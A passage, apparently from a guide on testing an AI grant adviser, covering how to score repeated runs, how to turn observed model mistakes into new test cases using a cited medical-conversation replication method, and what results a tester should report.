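Some benchmarks report almost the opposite. Pu and colleagues count a task as solved if *any* of three attempts succeeds, and by that measure the same adviser would score

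1 − 0.4³ = 94%.

That is a reasonable measure of ability but a misleading one of safety, because the owner has only one conversation.

The tester should count the cases with four successes instead of calculating their number from the average, because failures can cluster in particular cases, as they did in τ-Rec-Books.

Repeated runs don't replace new cases, because four interviews about each of 40 firms are not 160 independent tests. Miller suggests averaging the runs for each case and then calculating the uncertainty across cases. In an example where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across cases, running each case twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, running it four times reduces it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

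### Turn real omissions into new cases

A test written in advance will leave out bars that nobody thought of. When the adviser misses one in use, the tester can turn the failure into a new case. Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*, automated much of this process:

1. One model plays a patient and another a doctor.
2. Two judge models score the conversation and note the doctor's mistakes.
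3. Another model turns each mistake into a short message from a patient, designed to provoke the same mistake.
4. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer the message. If either repeats the mistake, the case stays. If neither does, the writing model can try a harder version.
5. Medical experts check a sample of the cases.

Of 7,010 mistakes, 3,390 (48%) recurred. The recurrence rate was 66% for contraindications but only 3% for lifestyle advice. The fourth step is useful because it separates mistakes that models tend to repeat from ones that happened once. The fifth step is also necessary, because experts reviewed 299 cases and confirmed only 211 distinct ones.

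The method needs one change before it can test whether a model asks for missing facts, because the new messages contain all the details that made the original advice a mistake. In one example, a doctor model recommended an antidepressant and said there were no major interactions, although the patient took ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding. The new message mentions the ibuprofen, so it tests only whether a model uses that fact. For the grant adviser, the tester should give the missed fact to the simulated owner, leave it out of the opening message, and add an eligible twin. The simulated owner must also follow its disclosure rule, or the case won't test the adviser's questions.

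Cases built from known failures should have their own score. On the expert-confirmed cases in one such medical test, GPT-5.2 scored 53%, the highest of twelve models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20%. Scores on a test built this way are a poor guide to how often the models make such mistakes with ordinary patients. A developer can rerun the failure cases to check that old faults haven't returned, and use a separate random sample of firms to estimate how often the adviser fails.

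### What to report

A tester who publishes results for the grant adviser should give:

- the version of the scheme's rules, and how the tester decided which facts were decisive
- the adviser's model version, instructions, tools and reasoning setting, and the turns it was allowed and used
- the simulated owner's disclosure rule, and how often the owner broke it
- the number of barred firms, eligible firms and different bars, and whether any cases came from past failures
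- separate elicitation rates for disqualifying and routine facts at the moment of the first recommendation, with intervals that allow for grouping
- the share of pairs passed, and the share of eligible firms told not to apply
- the share of barred firms that got the right advice in every run, and the number of runs
- how often the judge agreed with people on the disqualifying facts alone.
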